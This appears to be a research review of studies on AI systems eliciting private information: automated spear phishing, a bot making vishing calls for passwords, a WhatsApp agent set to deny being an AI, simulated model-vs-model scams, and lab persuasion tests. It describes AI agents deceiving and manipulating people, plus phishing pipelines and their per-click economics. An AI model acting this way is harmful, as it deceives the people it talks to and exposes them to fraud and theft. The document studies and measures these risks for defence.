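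The London School of Economics (LSE, 2025) reports that people wrote 142 percent more words in AI interviews than in open text boxes. Sociology doctoral students rated the interviews about as good as those of an average human expert also using a chat window. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cites research in which chatbot surveys drew more informative answers than standard web forms. These results support the London trial's finding that people reveal more in a chat than on a form, although people naturally write more when an interviewer asks follow-up questions.

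People also seem fairly willing to discuss sensitive subjects with an AI. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) included questions about personal finances, crime and violence. Most people who answered a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as they would have been with a human, but only six, all in the second round of the survey, said they were more comfortable with the AI.

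In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people took part in chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic, and many shared more personal information than the research needed, without the chatbot having to trick them. Lermen and colleagues showed that even the transcript of a well-meant interview can be used to identify the person interviewed.

### From willing interviewees to guarded targets

The people in these interviews had agreed to take part and could usually see why the researchers wanted their answers. Many received payment or a free lunch. Patients who want a diagnosis and applicants who want a job have an even stronger reason to talk to an AI interviewer. Success with such people is weak evidence that an AI could get a password or an employer's secret from someone trying to protect it. The interviews are better evidence about people who don't feel they have anything to protect, such as Marta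 in the dog group, because they show that an AI can keep such a person talking for half an hour and get detailed answers.

No published study seems to have trained a model to elicit information covertly and then tested it on people. Zhan and colleagues relied on prompts, as did *Power of Words*, which warned that fine-tuning could make such attacks more flexible and more harmful. An intelligence agency or criminal group that had trained such a model would have little reason to publish, so the lack of studies is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

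The benign research shows that such training would be harder than rewarding a model for every new fact. Most of these rewards require the developer to know the truth about each person in advance, which is easy with invented users but difficult with real ones. A model trained on invented users may learn what works on them, and they seldom become suspicious, give false answers or end the conversation. De Lima and Yang's reward can be calculated from transcripts alone, but it gives credit for new names and places whether or not they are true.

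However, a model may not need to be trained for covert elicitation to be used for it. The curiosity reward trains a model to find out what kind of person it is talking to, a skill a tutor needs to adapt its lessons. If the company behind the tutor secretly used the conversations to build profiles for advertisers, the tutor would be eliciting information in the sense used here, without any change to its weights.

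## Phishing experiments by email, telephone and long chat

The people in those interview studies had agreed to answer questions. Phishing experiments are closer to an attack, because the sender or caller lies about who they are and the target usually doesn't know which message is the test. But most of these experiments measure compliance, such as whether someone clicks a link or installs an app. The main experiment with live phone calls counted the secrets people gave away in conversation, but those secrets were invented for the experiment.

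### Two email experiments

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent phishing emails to 101 people and measured the share who clicked the link. The participants had answered flyers and emails around universities offering a $5 gift card, and had signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. An AI agent looked people up on the web and wrote profiles of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) turned each profile into an email.

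The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group received the automated emails unedited, and another received automated emails that two of the researchers had checked and sometimes edited. A third group received an email written by human experts. The control group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it.

| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click rate |
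|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human expert | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| Automated | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| Automated, with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The researchers judged that the agent found accurate and sufficient information in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent. Participants had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to identify.

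Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory anti-phishing training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web for it. Small open-weight models then condensed the first five results into a profile, invented a sender such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email.

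The search found information on 4,010 people. Of these, 3,310 received automated personalized emails, and a senior researcher wrote individual emails to another 100 chosen at random. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
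| Personalised automatically | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's 10.0 percent click rate for automated emails is a share of emails sent, but its other rates are based on emails delivered. The table uses emails delivered for every rate. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9 percent.

### Why the click rates differ

Automated emails did about five times as well in the first experiment as in the second. Better models can explain only part of the gap, because emails written by people also did more than twice as well in the first experiment.

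How the 101 volunteers were recruited probably matters more. They had asked for emails based on information they had just supplied, so they roughly expected a message about their field. Some were also looking for opportunities, and one explained that they were already applying for similar research programmes.

The German employees had not volunteered, but a week before the first phishing email the university told them that an exercise was coming, sent them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. It had also run two phishing exercises in 2024, with click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 percent, so many of them had already seen simulated phishing. Czybik and colleagues cite research suggesting that people click more when nobody warns them, and they regard their figures as a lower bound.

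Click rates also vary between organisations, so neither 54 percent nor 10 percent is a general success rate for AI phishing. In an experiment by Weinz and colleagues on 36,699 people, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, some click rates exceeded 30 percent, particularly at smaller companies.

### Whether the models matched people

The two experiments also produced different results on how automated emails compare with human ones, mainly because the human experts worked differently. In the smaller experiment, the experts wrote essentially one text, an invitation to a research project broad enough to suit many fields, and sent it to all 24 people in their group. The model wrote a different email for each person, so the experiment compared individual emails with a good template. In the German experiment, the expert did the same job as the model, tailoring every email with five minutes to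 read about the person and two minutes to write.

The models also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters because they assumed a careful attacker would avoid an AI company's servers. In a small side trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models.

The small group sizes are another reason to doubt the parity result. Of the people sent expert emails, 13 of 24 clicked, compared with 14 of 26 for the automated emails, so the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. A formatting error also expanded the hyperlink in 11 of the expert emails, yet 72 percent of those recipients clicked, compared with about five of the other 13, or 38 percent. Without the error, the automated emails might have outperformed the expert ones, but the numbers are too small to tell.

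The German result is more certain. Even allowing for the small number of emails written by the expert, their true click rate was probably between 17 and 34 percent, well above the rate for the automated emails. But one expert wrote all of them, and another might have done better or worse.

Czybik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, with 112 people, in which GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44 percent and human experts' emails up to 79 percent. Better models may partly explain the parity in the newer experiment, but the experts' own rate also fell, from 79 to 54 percent, so something else must have changed too. All these models are now old, and current ones may write better phishing emails.

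### How much personalisation helped

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Part of that gap exists because personalised emails could go only to people about whom some information was public, while most of the generic emails went to people with no public information.

The researchers had anticipated this and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. This group clicked more often than the other recipients of generic emails, averaging about 6 percent and ranging from 3.3 to 7.6 percent by subgroup. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is still a substantial effect for an automated system that starts from an email address.

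More information about the recipient did not make the emails more effective. Click rates were 12.7 percent for people with short profiles, 12.1 percent for those with medium ones and about 6 percent for those with long ones. The researchers found that the models paraphrased long profiles more and kept fewer concrete details, which may have made the emails vaguer. People with a large public presence might also receive more unsolicited invitations and delete them more quickly. Click rates for generic emails did not clearly fall as profiles got longer, which supports the first explanation, but the generic subgroups were small.

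### What a click measures

A click shows that somebody complied with a request, but not that an attacker learned anything from them. In both experiments, the link led to a harmless page with a survey or security advice, and nobody had to enter a password. There was also no conversation in which recipients could add to the personal information the system had already gathered from the web.

The experiments are still relevant to elicitation because they show what an attacker can do with information they have obtained. In the smaller experiment, among people who explained their reaction, about 40 percent in the automated groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group and nobody in the control group. A chatbot that had learned what someone was working on could supply the same sort of detail.

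### Live calls from a bot

For *Sounds Vishy* (2025), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a bot that makes telephone calls by itself. One program transcribes the other person's speech, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4-Turbo writes a reply, and another program speaks it.

The 240 participants, recruited through Prolific, each played a secretary at an invented company and had a sheet of facts to consult during calls. Some facts were public, such as the company's address and annual revenue. Others were sensitive, including the chief executive's direct telephone number and the secretary's password and Social Security number.

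Each participant took three calls in random order, and the researchers didn't tell them that all the callers were bots. Two calls were harmless, one from a courier and one from a possible business partner. In the other call, the bot posed as the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's number, as IT support to get the password, or as human resources to get the Social Security number.

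This counts as elicitation because the secretary doesn't know who is really asking or why.

The researchers ran the experiment four times, with 60 new people and a stronger warning each time. Each figure in the table for a single secret is out of 20.

| Instructions to the secretary | Telephone number | Social Security number | Password | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
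| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples that included all three secrets | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A video that also described earlier telephone attacks on the company | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Altogether, 124 people (52 percent) disclosed the secret. The 33 percent figure applies only to the group with the strongest warning. Of the 180 people who received any warning, 78 (43 percent) disclosed it.

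### Which warnings helped

Disclosures fell most when the instructions listed what the secretary should protect. The effect was clearest for the telephone number. A general warning about confidential information reduced disclosures only from 18 to 17, but listing direct numbers reduced them to eight. People may not think of a manager's telephone number as confidential until somebody says so, which fits DCSA's point that people underestimate what information is worth. The video added little, and a difference of three people could easily be chance.

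These warnings worked much better than the briefing in Rantamäki and colleagues' Scharff experiment, perhaps because the secretaries only had to recognise and refuse a request for something on a list, without guessing what the caller already knew. Of the 116 who didn't disclose the secret, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Such a list would probably help less against someone like Marta's stranger, who never asks for the sensitive fact directly.

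Suspecting a machine did not reliably protect people. After the researchers revealed that the callers were bots, 82 percent of participants said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Even if that group included everyone who kept the secret, at least 81 of its members disclosed it. Some of the reported suspicion may be hindsight, and the question covered all three calls, so a participant could have become suspicious after the attack. But participants could also have suspected a bot during the attack and still disclosed the secret, because their job was to help callers and a caller who sounds artificial can still seem to have a legitimate request.

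Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often. Successful attacks lasted 92 seconds on average, compared with 109 seconds for all attacks. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer calls gave people more time to notice something wrong. Another explanation is that the bot ended the call once it had the information it was requesting.

The bot had obvious weaknesses. It often paused for about two seconds before replying and sometimes interrupted people who were spelling out a password. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, it invented one, and the participant ended the call. Current voice systems may do better.

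The experiment is also less informative about uplift because, apart from a small side test, no humans made the same calls. It is therefore unclear whether a human fraudster would have got more. The researchers excluded 20 people whose answering machines took a call, although an attacker would count those calls as failures.

### Judging recorded calls

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) studied far more people, 4,100 American adults, who judged a call from a recording or transcript rather than receiving one. The recordings used voices from several AI systems, along with human voices for comparison.

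Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 percent of participants said they would or might comply. The highest figure was 36 percent, for a call from a supposed relative in distress. Some AI voices received ratings similar to those of human voices, or slightly better.

This 16.5 percent is not comparable with ViKing's 52 percent because it comes from people judging recordings in a survey. They had time to think and didn't have to refuse anybody, whereas someone who believes a sister is in trouble may act before thinking. On the other hand, they could say yes without losing money, which a real caller would ask for. The survey is therefore better for comparing voices and stories than for predicting how many people would fall for a real call.

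How persuasive people found the caller predicted their answer better than whether they thought it was an AI. This is consistent with the ViKing result, but people inclined to comply will probably also call the caller persuasive, so the finding is partly circular. Participants were also not good at telling AI voices from human ones. They correctly labelled about 70 percent of the AI voices but less than half of the human voices, which suggests that they had become suspicious of everyone.

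Smaller or older studies have tested more realistic calls. *It Really Worked!* simulated a scam call in the cloned voice of someone the participant knew, from a telephone number the participant trusted. Only 14 people took part, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, so the study describes their experiences rather than measuring a success rate. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) ran ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university without warning them in advance. Their study predates current language models, but it shows that researchers can run unannounced calls on a large scale.

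### A week of chat

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds a close relationship over weeks of messages, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the relationship-building stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Their experiment is the longest described here, and it begins to show whether people stay interested for more than a few minutes, which the London and Beijing chatbot trials left open.

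Each of the 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, one of which was an AI agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants thought that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. The agent waited before replying, made small typing mistakes, kept summaries of earlier days and sometimes restarted the conversation after a long silence. The researchers set it up to deny being an AI.

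The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training. The human and AI partners followed similar seven-day plans, which the researchers based on real scammers' manuals but kept platonic. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

At the end of the week, participants rated how much they trusted each partner.

| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
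| Emotional trust | AI higher | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | AI higher | 0.020 |
| Reliability | No significant difference | 0.076 |
| Trust in online communication | No significant difference | 0.085 |
| Overall trust score | AI higher | 0.007 |

On the last day, each partner also tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of participants and the human partners with 18 percent.

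### Why the AI partner did better

Participants described the AI as attentive, positive and good at listening. They also sent it between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages. The AI was probably easier to reach, since it had no other duties and the human partners chatted as part of their working day. Some of the extra trust may come from availability and effort rather than skill. That would still help a real attacker, because an AI can give every target the same attention.

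The human partners are also a weak substitute for professional fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their partners had neither months of practice nor the same pressure to succeed. The trial shows that an AI could win more trust than briefly trained university staff, but it did not compare the AI with experienced scammers.

The app result is less convincing than the trust ratings. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, with different reasons for installing them, so some people may have found one app more useful.

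The percentages also correspond to small numbers of people, about ten who complied with the AI and four who complied with a human. Because everyone had both an AI and a human partner, the right test counts only people who complied with one and not the other. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's (p = 0.03).

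A few participants suspected the AI during the week, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. When it once forgot a participant's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this. After learning that one of their partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but it also suggests that there were clues people might have used if they had known to look for them.

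Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the chats. The rest had agreed to keep talking, unlike a stranger who can ignore an unexpected message. The trial therefore provides little evidence about first contact, when an attacker may lose most targets, or about relationships that last for months.

The researchers also report results for trust and compliance, but not how much personal information each partner obtained, which would matter most for elicitation. A week of friendly messages could easily reveal a person's job, family and daily routine. Someone could count the disclosures in the saved conversations with the kind of software that Zhan and colleagues used.

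### Cost per target

Czybik and colleagues estimate that each automated email costs less than 3 cents, or about $120 for all 4,010 people with public information, including 50 hours of graphics card rental. At a click rate of 10 percent, each click costs about 30 cents. Their human expert needed seven minutes per email and, despite a much higher click rate, about 29 minutes per click.

In the smaller experiment, an automated email cost about 4 cents to produce, and doing the same research and writing by hand took 34 minutes. Heiding and colleagues also estimated whether phishing pays. Leaving out wages, their formula comes to this:

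expected profit per email = m · p · q − c

Here, m is the money from a successful attack, p is the click rate, q is the chance that a click leads to any money, and c is the cost of running the model and sending the email. With a payoff of $136, a click rate of 54 percent, a q of 2.35 percent and a cost of 5 cents, an automated email earns about $1.67. If each email takes one minute of human time, that is roughly $100 an hour before wages. An expert who spends 30 minutes on each email earns about $3.40 an hour.

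The least certain number is q. Its value, 2.35 percent, is the median share of clicks that lead to a sale in legitimate marketing, and the share for fraud may be very different. At the lowest value the researchers tried, 0.6 percent, automated phishing no longer pays better than an average American job. If the German click rate of 10 percent replaces the 54 percent rate, income falls to about $16 an hour before wages. That is less than half the average American wage, but several times the global average the researchers use.

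The comparison with experts is also flawed because, in the model, every expert email takes 30 minutes, yet the experts got their 54 percent with largely the same text, which takes almost no time to resend. For a group with similar interests, such a template might be the most cost-effective option. The researchers argue that it would work less well on a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

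An attacker must also build the system first, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would cost about $16,000. They calculate that a criminal earning the global average wage would break even after roughly 2,800 to 46,000 targets, depending on q. An attacker who copied an existing tool would break even much sooner.

Telephone calls cost more. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, an earlier version of the ViKing paper, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) estimate that each attack call costs 39 cents, most of it for the artificial voice. Dividing by the success rates gives about 50 cents per disclosure from participants who received no warning and $1.16 from those who received the strongest warning. Each disclosure would cost more in a real campaign, because these participants were expecting the calls, and many real targets would not answer or would hang up immediately.

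In the 2026 voice study, Heiding and colleagues conclude that human callers would lose money at American wages, while several AI voices might be profitable. They estimate that these voices would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, far less than their figure for email. At that rate, the software would have to make calls nonstop for more than seven months to pay for its development.

Scam operations may use forced labour instead of a model for long chats. Scam workers and managers told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a commercial model. Models have since become cheaper, so this may no longer be true everywhere.

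### What role-played secrets can show

ViKing's 52 percent is the closest of these figures to a success rate for elicitation, but as in the Scharff experiments, the secrets were invented and people had nothing to lose by revealing them. Participants were also paid to play a helpful secretary, so some may have read out the secret because it was on the sheet and a caller asked for it.

The experiment could also understate how often such calls succeed. Participants knew they were in an experiment, and some would have guessed what was being tested from an instruction not to reveal passwords. A secretary who gets a call from IT support at work has no such hint. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to the real world.

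Role-play is more useful for comparing conditions. All four groups had the same artificial job, so the artificiality can't easily explain why disclosures fell from 46 to 20 as the warnings became stronger. The role-play also shows that the bot could hold a conversation, keep to its pretext, cope with many unexpected questions and get a specific fact in under two minutes.

A more realistic test could borrow from the German email experiment. An employer that already runs phishing exercises could have a bot call its staff without announcing the day, ask for information they actually protect, and end the call as soon as they start to reveal it. Having human callers use the same pretexts would show whether the bot does better or worse than a person. The researchers would record only whether the employee began to answer, so they would never hold a real password.

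## Simulated conversations and laboratories' capability tests

An unannounced telephone test on an employer's staff could take months to arrange, and AI developers release new models faster than that. Anthropic, for example, published safety reports on two new releases three weeks apart in September 2026. Developers therefore run many of their tests by having one model talk to another instead of to a person. These tests are cheap and harm nobody, but most do not measure elicitation, and their scores can depend heavily on which model plays the target.

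### How a test without people works

One model plays the questioner and receives a goal, such as finding out when someone's home is empty. Another plays the target and receives a description of the person to play. A third model, or a fixed rule, determines whether the questioner succeeded.

To simulate Marta's conversation in the dog group, a developer could have one model play the target and another the questioner. The target's instructions would describe her job, her shift and her walks, and might add that she doesn't tell strangers when she is out. The questioner's instructions would state the goal but none of those facts. A program would pass messages between the two models until one ended the conversation or they reached a limit on turns. A rule could then search the transcript for "half past three". A judge model could also recognise that "I'm back mid-afternoon" gives away nearly the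 same thing, but it would sometimes make mistakes.

Because the developer invented Marta's life, they can easily check whether her answers are true. Zhan and colleagues could check only a few basic facts about some of their participants. The developer can also repeat the conversation a thousand times and change one detail of the questioner's instructions, which would be impossible with a real person, who would remember the last attempt.

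### 18,648 simulated scams

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues generated 18,648 conversations between a model playing a scammer and a model playing the victim. They paired each of eight models with every model, including itself, in English and Chinese. The ten scenarios came from fraud types described by China's Ministry of Public Security, such as fake investments, online romance and fake police officers.

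Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, and both sides used placeholders instead of real account numbers or codes. At the end, the scammer model reported the outcome. Two people checked each report against the transcript and corrected any errors.

| Outcome | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| The victim identified the scam | 32.6% | 37.9% |
| No clear result | 41.3% | 29.6% |
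| The conversation broke down | 20.7% | 28.4% |

Conversations without a clear result lasted more than nine turns on average, so most probably reached the limit. Those that broke down lasted fewer than three, mainly because a model's safety training stopped it from continuing.

The scammers usually relied on pressure and false authority. They tried to move the victim to a private channel in over 80 percent of conversations in each language, and claimed professional credentials about as often. They created urgency in 78 percent of English conversations and 51 percent of Chinese ones. The victims typically responded by asking for proof, delaying, or refusing to change channels. These percentages are rough because software sorted whole conversations into topics and the researchers then decided which strategies each topic involved.

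Only about a fifth of the conversations involved building rapport, which is central to elicitation, and fewer than half involved asking for sensitive information. A conversation could also count as a success without any disclosure. In one sample conversation counted as a success, the victim agreed to open an account and make a small test deposit. The simulation is therefore better evidence about hurried fraud than about patient information gathering.

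The success rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Success as scammer, English | Success as scammer, Chinese | Fell for the scam as victim, English | Fell for the scam as victim, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
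| GLM-4.6 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4% | 2.4% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.4% | 0.3% | 16.5% | 8.8% |

In English conversations, the choice of victim affected success rates about as much as the choice of scammer. Rates ranged from 0.4 to 14.5 percent across scammers and from 0.8 to 16.5 percent across victims. A developer could make the same model look harmless or dangerous by choosing a different victim for it.

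Breakdowns make the comparison between languages less reliable. Grok 4's success rate as a scammer was more than twice as high in English as in Chinese, but 51 percent of its Chinese conversations broke down, compared with 12 percent of its English ones. When those conversations are excluded, its success rates were 9.7 percent in English and 7.7 percent in Chinese, which means much of the apparent difference in skill came from safety training.

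Yuan and colleagues warn against treating these rates as estimates of how often real scams succeed. They wanted to study how the conversations develop, and chose models that would play the scammer for more than one turn.

### Codewords, money and simulated phishing

OpenAI's MakeMeSay is a game in which an attacker model tries to get a target model to say a codeword. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety report xAI published with the model, the attacker can't say the codeword itself, and it loses if the target guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns. If the word were "canal", for example, the attacker might start a conversation about holidays in Venice.

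This test is structured more like elicitation than the other laboratory tests described here. The attacker wants something specific, has to hide what it is, and loses if the target works it out. The Scharff experiments also measured whether sources could tell what the interviewer wanted. But a codeword isn't a secret, because the target has no reason to protect the word "canal" and the attacker learns nothing from hearing it.

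OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 model on the game, playing 1,600 games per model, and o1 won 40 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for GPT-4o. These figures come from the UK government's notes on its own version of the test. In a trial run of the UK version, the tested model won 35 percent of its games, but with only 20 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent.

In 2026, xAI reported much lower scores, 13 percent for Grok 4 and 8 percent for Grok 4.20. Its target was Grok 3 Mini, which didn't exist in 2024, so these scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's. xAI calls the game a "particularly simple" test of manipulation and concludes from the low score that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. The score doesn't establish this, because manipulating people may require different skills from the game. A model could be bad at steering a conversation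 toward one arbitrary word and still be good at getting people to talk about themselves.

In OpenAI's other game, MakeMePay, a "con-artist" model tries to persuade a "mark" that has $100 to donate some or all of it, according to the UK government's *Make Me Pay*. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reports that o1 got money about 25 percent of the time before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11 percent afterwards. The drop could mean that the model became less willing to play a con artist rather than less able to.

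Meta's phishing test allows a longer conversation. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), one language model generates a profile of a victim, with a job, interests and a location, and another plays the victim. The model under test must build rapport and persuade the victim to compromise their security. People and a judge model then grade the attempt.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24 percent of attempts and the much larger Llama 3 405B in only 14 percent. But Llama 3 70B also played the victim and judged the results. It may have favored text in its own style, which would give the smaller model an advantage it wouldn't have with people.

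All of these 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old.

Other tests involve no conversation. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rates generated emails on eight qualities, including persuasiveness, emotional manipulation and natural language. These ratings can show whether an email resembles successful phishing, but not whether a recipient would reply or what they would reveal.

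### Google DeepMind's tests on people

Google DeepMind has tested how well AI models can persuade and deceive people. In one of its 2024 tasks, Web of Lies, a model had short conversations with participants about simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. It argued for the correct answer in half of the conversations and the wrong answer in the rest. Before and after each conversation, the researchers asked participants which answer they believed.

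*Gemma 2* (2024) reports a persuasion test with 100 participants. Human persuaders shifted beliefs toward the wrong answer by 23 percent, with a margin of error of 14 points. The best of the four models shifted them by 9 percent, and Gemma 2 had no measurable effect. The models were about as good as the humans at arguing for the truth. The experiment was a useful test of lying, but the participants had no private information for the model to discover.

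DeepMind's later work concerns harmful manipulation, which it defines as influencing people by undermining their ability to reason. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) measures how often the model used manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users and with people, and separately measures whether the tactics worked. For the second measurement, researchers ran a study with 610 people in Britain, some of whom read flashcards instead of talking to the model. They measured changes in opinion and whether participants would donate money or sign a petition.

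Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) expanded this work to nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and again found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success. Results also differed between countries and topics, and the model was least effective on health (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

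These findings suggest that counting the techniques in a transcript may be a poor test of elicitation. A chatbot that constantly flatters people might learn much less than one that asks a single well-chosen question.

DeepMind has published its study materials, and other researchers could adapt them. The chatbot could try to find out how much a participant had saved, instead of trying to change their opinion about an investment. The flashcards would then be a poor comparison, and a form that openly asked for the figure would be better.

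### What current system cards measure

Anthropic tests whether a model can run a covert influence campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of Mythos without safeguards scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the test to be informative.

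Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower score on the same test. Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a section on influence campaigns. Planning such a campaign may require some of the same skills as elicitation, but its purpose is to influence an audience, not to learn what one person knows.

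Many other tests measure a model's willingness to do something harmful when asked. In Anthropic's multi-turn test conversations about tracking and surveillance, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles requests for help with fraud more safely than its predecessor. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes requests for help with social engineering attacks.

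A model that refuses is less useful to an attacker, and how often models refuse varies a great deal between developers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

xAI tested how often its Grok models cooperate when a system prompt encourages misuse. The test is especially relevant to elicitation because eliciting chatbots are usually built with system prompts. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1 and 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts, an ability that also makes it more useful to honest businesses.

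None of these tests measures how many true, private facts a model can get from someone who doesn't know the conversation's purpose. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, none of which covers elicitation.

### What a sound measure needs

A good test of elicitation would measure five things:

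- **Items obtained.** The test should count disclosures, and count targeted ones separately. People who leave early should stay in the average.
- **Truth.** Researchers should check answers against records or against facts that they gave participants in advance.
- **Sensitivity.** Researchers should weight each kind of information before they see the results, so that they can't choose weights that favour one chatbot.
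- **Noticing.** Researchers should ask participants what they thought the chatbot wanted, before revealing the study's purpose. They should ask the same question about a chatbot with no hidden aim, because some people will be suspicious of any chatbot.
- **Uplift.** Other participants should talk to a human questioner with the same goal and pretext, or fill in a form that asks for the same facts.

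The count, truth and noticing can be combined into one figure:

true unnoticed items = n · t · (1 − d)

Here, n is the average number of items per conversation, t is the share that are true, and d is the share of conversations in which the person notices the hidden aim. The following example is invented:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Items per conversation | 10 | 7 |
| Share of items that are true | 40% | 90% |
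| Share of conversations in which the person notices | 50% | 10% |
| True unnoticed items | 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 5.7 |

Chatbot A collects more items, but chatbot B collects almost three times as many that are both true and unnoticed. The London trial's published figures don't allow this kind of calculation for its direct and reciprocal chatbots.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that people who notice the aim give as many items, and as many true ones, as people who don't. That is unlikely, since someone who becomes suspicious may start to lie. If every conversation with chatbot A yields ten items, the actual figure could be anywhere from zero, if all the true items came from people who noticed the aim, to 4.0, if they all came from people who didn't. For chatbot B, with seven items in every conversation, the range is only 5.6 to 6.3.

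Chatbot B wins in either case, but if the numbers were closer, the assumption could decide which chatbot wins. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting the true items in each conversation and setting the count to zero if the person noticed.

Weighting items by sensitivity could reverse the chatbots' ranking. Suppose an income counts for five points and a hobby for one. If chatbot A's 2.0 items are all incomes and chatbot B's 5.7 are all hobbies, A scores 10 and B scores 5.7. No set of weights is right for every attacker, because a burglar cares about Marta's shift and a fraudster cares about her savings. Publishing results for each kind of information as well as a total would therefore help.

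What a chatbot's score means also depends on how well a person would do. If a human questioner got 5.0 true unnoticed items per conversation, chatbot B's uplift would be 0.7, and chatbot A would do worse than the human. Chatbot A might still be worth using if it were much cheaper, so a test should report costs too.

### Whether simulated targets behave like people

A simulation could produce all the numbers for this formula, but they would be useful only if the simulated target behaved like a person. Simulated targets may be too compliant, because developers train models to answer questions, and a model playing Marta faces no risk of burglary and has no other demands on its time. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the idea that the victim could leave appeared in none of the Chinese conversations and under 2 percent of the English ones, whereas real people often stop replying to strangers.

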